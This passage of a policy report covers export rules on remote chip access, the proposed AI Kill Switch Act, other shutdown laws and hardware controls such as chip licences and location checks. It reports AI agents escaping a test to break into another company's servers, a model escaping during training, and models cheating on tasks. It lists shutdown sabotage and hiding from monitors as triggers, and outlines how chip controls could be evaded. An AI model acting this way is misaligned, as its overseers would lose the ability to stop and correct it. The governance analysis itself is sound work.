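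The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch for the figure. At the rate assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but they could run 23 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The rule can therefore apply to inference and fairly small training projects that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss. A provider also only has to determine how much capacity a customer rents and who owns the customer, not what the customer is computing.

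A company that sells chips to a data centre must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including their owners. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The checks may have to go further, because a permitted customer could be training or running models for a Chinese company.

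BIS had used a similar condition in January 2026, when it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. The rule required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users, and exporters to list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

It is unclear whether BIS had the authority to issue the November rule, since it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a change in the law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of this renting. The strongest legal argument for the rule is that it regulates what happens to American chips after export, which is more familiar than regulating a service.

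### Objections and replies

The privacy objection applies more to the 2024 proposal than to a system limited to large customers. The proposal would have made cloud companies collect identity details from every foreign customer, including someone renting one server for a small website. A company renting thousands of chips has less claim to anonymity, and European data protection law mainly protects individuals.

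Large customers still have trade secrets to protect. For this, Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip confirms a fact about a job, such as the compute it used, without revealing the code or data. As of 2024, developers had not fully tested this for AI training. It also would not stop a government from misusing the identity records. After the disputes over Microsoft's suspended accounts, European customers might see another reason to leave American providers if those providers had to report them to Washington. As a compromise, providers could report to a customer's own government if it is an ally with similar rules.

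The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia is good evidence that customers will move abroad to avoid controls. A duty that applied only to American cloud companies would probably have sent some customers to foreign competitors. The November rule is harder to avoid this way because it applies to the chips wherever they are, and most providers need American-designed chips. Heim and colleagues propose giving countries access to such chips only if they adopt similar oversight. They warn that this could hurt the American chip industry, and that it depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead. Each restriction also gives China and other countries more reason to develop their own chips.

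Customer checks have a weakness when a developer owns its data centre, because the company would be checking itself. Google and Meta train models on their own machines, and SpaceX trains Grok on its own. A provider that has invested in a developer has a similar conflict of interest, because it profits if the developer succeeds. Heim and colleagues propose applying the same duties to internal use and adding spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and a register of who owns advanced chips. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. Such measures could work, but they need government inspectors, and relying on cloud companies was meant to reduce the number needed.

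Better algorithms will also make any fixed threshold obsolete. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 29,000 chips 100 days to train could be matched three years later with about 3,600 chips in the same time. Regulators could lower the threshold, but that would catch more customers whose work is harmless. Heim and colleagues suggest considering other signs of risk, such as training on biological data or giving a model wide access to the internet. These are better measures of danger than compute, but a provider cannot see most of them in its billing records.

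The remaining objection is that private companies would judge their own customers. A provider may face penalties for serving the wrong customer but rarely for refusing a harmless one, so it has a reason to refuse whenever it is unsure. Nvidia has told customers it will not sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. This rule resembles a test BIS already applies to data centres with one main Chinese user, but Nvidia counts all Chinese customers together, so a data centre could lose its supply of chips without breaking any law.

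Heim and colleagues recommend formal rules on who may use compute at a given scale, with a way for customers to appeal and correct a problem. They also separate checking from punishment, so that a provider can report suspicions without having to decide the case. The 2024 proposal kept the two separate reasonably well, since Commerce would have chosen which foreign customers to cut off. Under the November rule, a data centre has to decide for itself whether a customer's hidden owner is Chinese, and it risks losing access to American chips if it is wrong.

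## The AI Kill Switch Act and earlier shutdown laws

The November export rule requires data centre operators to decide which customers they may serve. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill before Congress, would instead require the companies that run the largest AI models to be able to stop those models, and would let the US secretary of homeland security order the companies to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

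The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists twelve cosponsors, only two of them Republicans, and no votes on it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House and he will be part of their leadership.

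### What companies would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100 chip, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat less than the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's order. As chips became cheaper, a developer could use more compute before the bill applied, twice as much if rental prices halved.

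The bill covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others over a network, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. A cloud company that runs a developer's model itself, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock, could be covered if it earned enough from the model. A company that only rents machines to the developer probably would not be.

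Read literally, the revenue test counts revenue from that particular system, and a model released this year earned nothing last year. On that reading, the bill would not cover a new model until at least the following January, although people know least about a model's flaws in its first months. The secretary could close this gap by treating a developer's models as one technology, because the bill requires the secretary to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

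The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

The secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less compute, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The company would carry out any order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would get no shutdown control of its own and no direct access to the company's servers.

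### When the government could order a stop

The secretary, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would be enough:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
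- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

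Only the second trigger requires harm, and the last is very broad. Models quite often pursue unintended goals in a small way, for instance by cheating on a programming task. Perez cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which every frontier model tried to cheat. The exclusion would cover those tests, but not the same behaviour when a customer is using the model. The secretary could therefore probably find grounds for some kind of order against any leading developer. The main restraint is that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

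A company that received an order would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn affected users where it could, and confirm when it had finished. Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, and also makes it possible to run the model again.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting, so a shutdown could last until the secretary or a court ended it.

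Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day, so even the higher fine might cost a large developer less than obeying the order. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a developer would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

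### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify

The sponsors said they meant the bill to address both the Hugging Face break-in and the concerns behind the June order against Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the drafters could hardly have written it with that case in mind. The bill is also a poor fit for the case.

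Broadband Breakfast points to two difficulties. The break-in began inside a test, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The best answer is that the agents had left the controlled environment by the time they were running code on another company's servers. That would defeat a claim of red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in such an environment, but not clearly a claim of "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. The exclusion for testing makes sense because it lets developers provoke bad behaviour safely, and that reason does not extend to an attack on a third party. A court might well agree, but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test.

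The second, harder problem is that one of the two models involved was an unreleased research model. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, so OpenAI might qualify through Sol if the revenue test allowed it. An order could then cover the research model only if "technology" meant OpenAI's models in general. On a narrower reading, the government could have stopped Sol but not the research model, which did most of the damage. The escape of September 2026 raises only this second problem, because it happened during training, which the bill does not exclude.

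Even a valid order would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI was already blocking the test on the day it traced the attack to its own agents. An order might have helped afterwards, because OpenAI took until 29 July to find the last running version of the research model, and officials could have checked the company's work. The reporting deadline is also too long for an event like this. If OpenAI had started counting from the security alert of 27 June, its report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

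### Whether the June order would qualify

The facts behind the June order probably would not meet the bill's test. In the tests that prompted the order, Fable 5 did what Amazon's researchers asked. It had not resisted a shutdown, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses. The government could argue that Anthropic never intended the model to write attack code, but people had supplied the goal and got around the safeguards. The researchers' work may also count as structured testing.

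The bill applies once an incident has occurred, whereas officials in June were worried about what other users might do next. Requiring an incident first makes the power harder to abuse, but it also means the power can't be used against a danger that someone discovers beforehand.

If the secretary had been able to issue the June order under the bill, Anthropic could have received an answer to its objections within about a week, and Congress would have received a report. A court probably would not have ruled before Fable 5 returned, 19 days after the letter. The bill does not change export controls, so the Commerce Department could still send the same letter and avoid these procedures.

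### Earlier laws in California, Europe and Korea

In August 2024, the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047*, usually called SB 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some modified versions. Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The duty did not cover stolen copies or copies that other people had downloaded.

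The developer also had to describe in advance when it would shut a model down, publish that plan with limited redactions, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The state attorney general could sue for penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 per cent for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

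Unlike H.R. 9917, SB 1047 covered the companies that own the machines. The bill required the operator of a computing cluster to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, ask about the customer's plans and keep records. Foley & Lardner, another law firm, notes that the operator also had to be able to shut down any resources used to train or run the customer's models. That could have stopped a copy that the developer no longer controlled. However, the requirements used the same cluster size threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁰ operations a second, so they would not have applied to the operator of the 29,000-chip cluster in the earlier example.

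Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or policing, to build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. A person chosen by the organisation using the system can press it, but a public authority cannot. Other articles let regulators order systems off the market and the European Commission have a general-purpose model withdrawn, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports.

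South Korea has had an emergency shutdown power since 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Officials can act before an incident occurs, whereas the American bill would require one first. But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency might ask for a shutdown that the company cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency. The only provision on shutdown in Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how it might work.

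| Law | Who must be able to stop the system | Who can order a stop | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that run and sell the largest models | Secretary of homeland security | After a covered incident | In committee |
| SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models and operators of the largest clusters | No official | On conditions the developer sets | Vetoed in 2024 |
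| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | No authority, though the user's overseer can press the button | When the overseer thinks it necessary | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Korea, Article 60 | Nobody, though the minister may recommend it | Head of any central agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |

Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement to stop something, and most of those concern a service or how people use it. One California law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labelling of AI-generated content. Only the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. None of the seven fully specifies how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when they may restart.

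### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied real incidents using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. Each recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled disagreements using rules set in advance and personally reviewed many of the hard cases. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

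Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or 80 per cent. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were a company's decision about its own product, the most common kind. Government agencies accounted for 58 and courts for 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut systems off in 34 cases, and a technical cut-off inside the system worked in the remaining 32.

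In 340 of the 972 cases where nothing stopped the system, someone could have used an existing means but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified legal authority as missing in 506 and technology in 126. For systems that act with some independence, technology was more often the missing element, in 30 of 35 cases. That gives some support to a law like H.R. 9917, which would make companies build the capability to shut systems down. But most of the 30 cases involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

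The figure of 80 per cent describes the database better than it describes AI in general, because people are more likely to report a harm than a system that somebody quietly switched off in time. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since Perez rechecked 24 difficult or serious cases where the models agreed and changed five.

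The finding about missing legal authority is even weaker. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought the main obstacle was detecting such content could classify many of those cases as technical instead. Perez acknowledges this, and the general finding that harmful systems usually keep running does not depend on how these cases are classified.

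### The case for the bill and the objections

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a system that goes wrong. Events in 2026 support his claim about authority and process. The government stopped Fable 5 using an export law that was doubtfully suited to the purpose, and nobody outside OpenAI had a specific power to stop its agents. AI safety campaign groups, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, support the bill.

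Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the most prominent critic. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he accepts that companies sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to respond immediately to an attack. The July break-in supports his view, because the agents gained control of several clusters in less than 13 hours. An official who had to establish the facts and consult two other departments would struggle to act in that time. The bill may be more useful for ensuring that companies build and maintain the controls before an emergency.

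Thierer also thinks the government is more likely to misuse the power than to use it well. That concern is hard to dismiss after the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic, especially since the bill's triggers are so broad. Supporters can reply that officials already have powers with fewer safeguards, and that requiring a report to Congress and providing a way to go to court are improvements. But this reply is weaker because the bill adds a new power without replacing the existing ones. A narrower definition of losing control and an automatic expiry date would answer much of the objection without weakening the response to a real emergency.

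His third concern is that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline". This seems less serious for a requirement that companies be able to shut down their models. Perez examined the written safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that none required the company to build a way to halt a running model. OpenAI has since built Control Room for its research, so companies can do more than their policies require, but a legal minimum would still add something. Reason also compares the bill to the approvals and paperwork that it blames for holding back American commercial drones. The comparison is weak because H.R. 9917 would not require approval before a company released a model.

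An order could also harm people who depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that have built a model into their operations. The bill addresses it by listing milder measures, including a move to a backup, and by referring to critical infrastructure, but the secretary only has to consider these when writing the rules. The bill doesn't guarantee that a backup exists or has room for everyone. Perez proposes a separate duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or maintain the water supply.

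### Emergency orders to hosts

Perez's main proposal covers compute providers, companies that host models, and the gateways that connect agents to their tools, a layer that H.R. 9917 largely leaves out. An agency could order any of them to interrupt a particular activity when this was necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The order would have to identify the activity, give reasons and limit the disruption to other customers. It would also state the conditions for a restart and who could certify that they had been met. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still needed, and anyone affected could get a prompt review.

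The companies involved would agree on a plan before deployment, since no single company controls every place where an agent can be stopped. They would also have to verify that a stop order was genuine, or an attacker could use a false one to shut down a rival or a hospital. The agent should have no part in that check. Perez would delay actions that nobody can undo, so that a person could still cancel a large payment or recover a deleted file.

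Voluntary cooperation can achieve some of this. When the Conficker worm began infecting computers in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But one participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, because people would have quit.

A power to give orders to hosts would be most useful against an agent that pays for its own servers, because there may be no developer to receive an order. It would also let the government stop one customer's copy of an open-weight model without affecting the model's other users. The agency would still have to find the right host and account. If the agent had moved a copy to a data centre in another country, the agency would also need that country's government to issue an order.

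## Remote control of AI chips and plans for a global halt

A government can order a hosting company to shut down an AI system only if it has authority over that company. An off-switch inside the chip would work in any country, even if the chip's owner refused to cooperate. Some American lawmakers and AI safety researchers want chips that report their location, or that stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run. In 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of already selling such chips.

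### The dispute over the H20

In May 2025, House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required chip makers to include technology to track AI chips smuggled abroad. The bill also left room for further measures, including remote off-switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia in late July. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, and it demanded documents about this alleged backdoor, or hidden means of access. Nvidia was about to resume sales of the H20, a chip it had made for China to comply with US export rules, because Washington had just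 lifted its restrictions on the chip.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered both governments on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that the company's chips had no such features and should never have them, because a built-in off-switch would give hackers a single weak point to attack. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 and that gave the government a way to read the messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with it. Reber also compared a built-in switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He had no objection to optional software that the customer controls, such as the feature that wipes a lost phone.

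The post treats a secret backdoor and an openly disclosed off-switch as equally bad, but a buyer who knows about a switch can plan around it or choose another chip. The point about hackers applies to both the backdoor and the off-switch.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The House's select committee on China said the bill would require location checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to install tracking or remote-disabling technology, and accepted some existing security practices instead. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write the rules, and could have waived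 some of them if they threatened American competitiveness.

The version now before Congress directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that leaders needed to put the measure into the annual defence bill. Congress has yet to pass this bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Reports on the current text do not mention an off-switch.

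Nvidia already has optional tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. A small program on each server reports on the condition of the chips but can't change the server's settings. Nvidia says the newest chips also sign a daily report on their own configuration, which lets the company confirm that they are genuine and unaltered. The H100 and other chips of its generation can't use this check.

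On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The software still can't turn a chip off.

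The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a third of the number in Anthropic's May agreement with SpaceX. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It has also disclosed no penalty for ignoring it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will also keep sending people to check that chips are where they should be. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia chips in Malaysia said he would gladly install the software if it helped customers get approval, but worried that the new export rules were delaying honest buyers and "vilifying an entire region".

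### Locating a chip by signal delay

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location partly from how long signals take to reach it and return, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In the general form of this method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

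A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply within five milliseconds of sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. If somebody smuggled a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds. The smuggler could delay the replies but not speed them up, so the chip could never seem nearer to the server than it is.

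Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, put the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not to tell a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

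Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that the method's network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But a smuggler who copied the secret key out of a chip could have another computer answer from the right place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, which would still work. Inspectors would learn that it was missing, but not where it was.

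### Licences that a chip must renew

A chip that needed regular permission to run would eventually stop working if its owner hid it. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority, over the internet or on a storage device that somebody carries by hand.
2. The authority adds a new allowance, in days or in operations, and signs the message with its private key.
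3. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the hardware.
4. The chip counts down the allowance. If it reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down drastically.

Because the random number is different each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence.

Ansari describes a design by J. Petrie in which thousands of tiny security blocks, spread across the chip, each control some essential part of it. An owner would have to defeat a great many blocks to keep the chip working. Ten thousand blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the blocks would need to be larger to resist sophisticated attacks. A gentler RAND proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

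No AI chip is known to need such a licence today, but much of the technology exists. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers can pay to activate later. The H100 stores secret keys, checks its own software and counts the operations it performs.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues expect that a version using firmware, the basic software built into a device, could be ready within a year and run on existing chips, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Ansari thinks a licence that could withstand a government with the chip in its own laboratory still needs research. Both can be right, since the firmware version might be enough for a company that mainly wants to avoid paperwork.

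### How long a licence should last

If each licence lasts 90 days and the authority stops renewing them, it could take up to 90 days for every chip to stop, which could be too slow. The training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example took 29,000 chips 100 days. If the owner renewed every licence on the first day and the authority refused all later renewals, the run would be 90 per cent complete when the chips stopped.

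An allowance measured in operations makes the deadline less certain. At the rate assumed for that example, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days of continuous work. If its owner used it only half the time, an allowance of that size would last 180 days.

Shorter licences stop chips sooner but leave less time to repair a lost connection. The table assumes that each chip requests a new licence halfway through its current one.

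| Length of licence | Longest a chip can run after a refusal | Longest outage that every chip survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

Only the one-hour licence would reliably be quick enough for an attack like the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents took over several clusters in less than 13 hours. But it would make every data centre depend on a licensing service that must never be down for more than half an hour. For 100,000 chips, that service would have to issue 4.8 million licences a day.

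A wrongful refusal causes the same kind of harm. After a clerical error, an owner with a 90-day licence has at least 45 days to appeal, but under a one-hour licence a hospital's AI service could stop before anyone had read the appeal. Even the short appeal in the AI Kill Switch Act could take a week. Slowing a chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed instead of stopping it wouldn't help much, because the owner would need 100 chips to do the work of one.

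Long licences therefore seem more sensible, with emergencies left to the company running the machines, which can stop them much faster. The licence would matter when that company refused to act or the authorities could not find the chips.

### Sealed modules that enforce rules

A licence controls whether a chip runs, but not what it does. The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which would put a second processor beside the AI chip inside a sealed case. This processor would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip and block work that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

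To enforce such a limit, each module would attach a signed receipt to its results, recording the computation used to produce them. The next chip would add its own work and pass the receipt on, so the finished weights would come with a total for the whole run. This could expose a customer who divided a run among four cloud companies, as long as every chip used had a module. If somebody opened the case, the module would erase its secret keys and might blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

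The module could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them. A thief who copied the files could not use them without an approved chip, but the encryption would not stop the developer from misusing its own model.

Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. The ratings below date from April 2026.

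| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by software | Near-term | Nvidia's service, in use |
| Location check in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires research | Designs |
| Licence using existing security features | Near-term | The main components, and Intel's commercial precedent |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Requires research | A detailed design that nobody has manufactured |
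| FlexHEG module | Requires research | Designs |
| Approval by several governments | Speculative | An outline, with no prototype |

Nobody has yet measured how much a FlexHEG would slow a chip by checking everything that passed through it. Its designers are confident that some version would work, but they concede that early versions might be less secure and enforce only simple rules.

How much security a chip needs depends on who is attacking it. Ansari expects a company that wants to avoid licence fees to look for faults in the software. A better-funded group could measure a chip's power use to extract its key, or disturb its voltage to make the licence check malfunction. A government laboratory could cut into the circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. A government would do better to insert a flaw during design or manufacture,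 which would affect every chip. Because no hardware can be completely secure, Ansari recommends hardware that shows inspectors when somebody has tampered with it.

### Two plans for a worldwide halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose two plans and assess three by other people. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would stop only the largest training runs.

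| Plan | What it would halt | What would happen to chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Training above strict limits, and perhaps the use of dangerous existing models | Authorities would locate them, then shut them off or monitor their work |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Production of new AI chips | They could keep running, though controls on them would help |
| Compute Pause Button | Training above an agreed amount of compute | Owners would install new firmware or add sealed modules |

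In the Last-minute Wake-up plan, governments act only after AI has caused serious harm. They would first deal with the emergency, then monitor AI chips worldwide, restrict the release of powerful models and ban research into algorithms that would let developers train the same models with fewer chips. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers, but say this may be impossible if dangerous models have already spread or need very little compute.

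This plan depends less on remote control than it might seem. Barnett and colleagues give their lowest grade for technical readiness to location tracking and usage limits built into chips, and their highest to inspections and to controls installed in the data centre. An inspector who knows where the chips are can have someone disconnect the power. The difficulty is finding the chips, so Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking shipments soon and to reconstruct past sales from manufacturers' and distributors' records.

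Barnett and colleagues think it would be fairly simple, technically, to shut down a rogue AI confined to data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread across personal computers. The measures they list for further research include shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic weapons to destroy electronics over a wide area.

The moratorium would be easier to verify, because chip factories are large, expensive and few, and rival countries could see from satellite images and electricity use that one had closed. Its value would depend on how early it began. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, waiting two years to begin the moratorium would freeze the supply at ten times the level. The moratorium would also not affect models that existing chips can already train or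 run.

The Compute Pause Button combines licences with a register of chips, customer checks, export controls and production quotas, under an international body. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave that body to set and revise the limit on computation, but mention 10²⁵ operations as a figure that regulators often use. Licences alone would not enforce such a limit, because about 3,200 H100s with fresh 90-day allowances could together perform 10²⁵ operations without a renewal. The authority would also have to use inspections, cloud records or the receipts in a FlexHEG design to find out which chips were working together.

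Refusing to license a chip would also stop it from serving customers, because that work uses up the same allowance as training. A regulator who wanted to pause the training of one laboratory's new model without closing its public service would need to renew licences only for the chips running the service, then check that the laboratory wasn't using those chips for training instead.

The plan is weakest on old chips. An owner who expects a shutdown has good reason not to install the firmware, and a chip without it will keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest cutting uncooperative owners off from software updates, cloud services or even electricity. That might work on a company with a known address, but a government could protect its own data centres from all three.

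### Who would hold the keys

Reber's warning about hackers applies most strongly to a switch that works by remote command, where one stolen key could disable every chip. Someone who stole a licensing key could instead forge renewals and keep chips running during a halt. To shut down other people's chips under a licensing system, an attacker would have to keep the licensing service from working until the licences expired. With 90-day licences, the service would have at least 45 days to recover. The authority could not easily replace a leaked key, however, because the manufacturer would have fixed the matching public key in every chip.

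Requiring signatures from several governments would make theft harder. It could also prevent any one government from disabling the chips, but only if renewal did not require every government's signature. The table shows the effect with five governments, each holding one key.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Five | One |
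| Three of five | Three | Three |
| Five of five | One | Five |

Ansari describes proposals that would require approval from all or a majority of a set of governments. If all must agree, any one government can stop the chips by refusing to sign. In a group of five, a majority rule avoids this and still works if two governments are slow to respond. It would do little to reassure a country outside the group if the five were close allies. Nobody has worked out who would choose the governments, or what should happen if several failed to answer.

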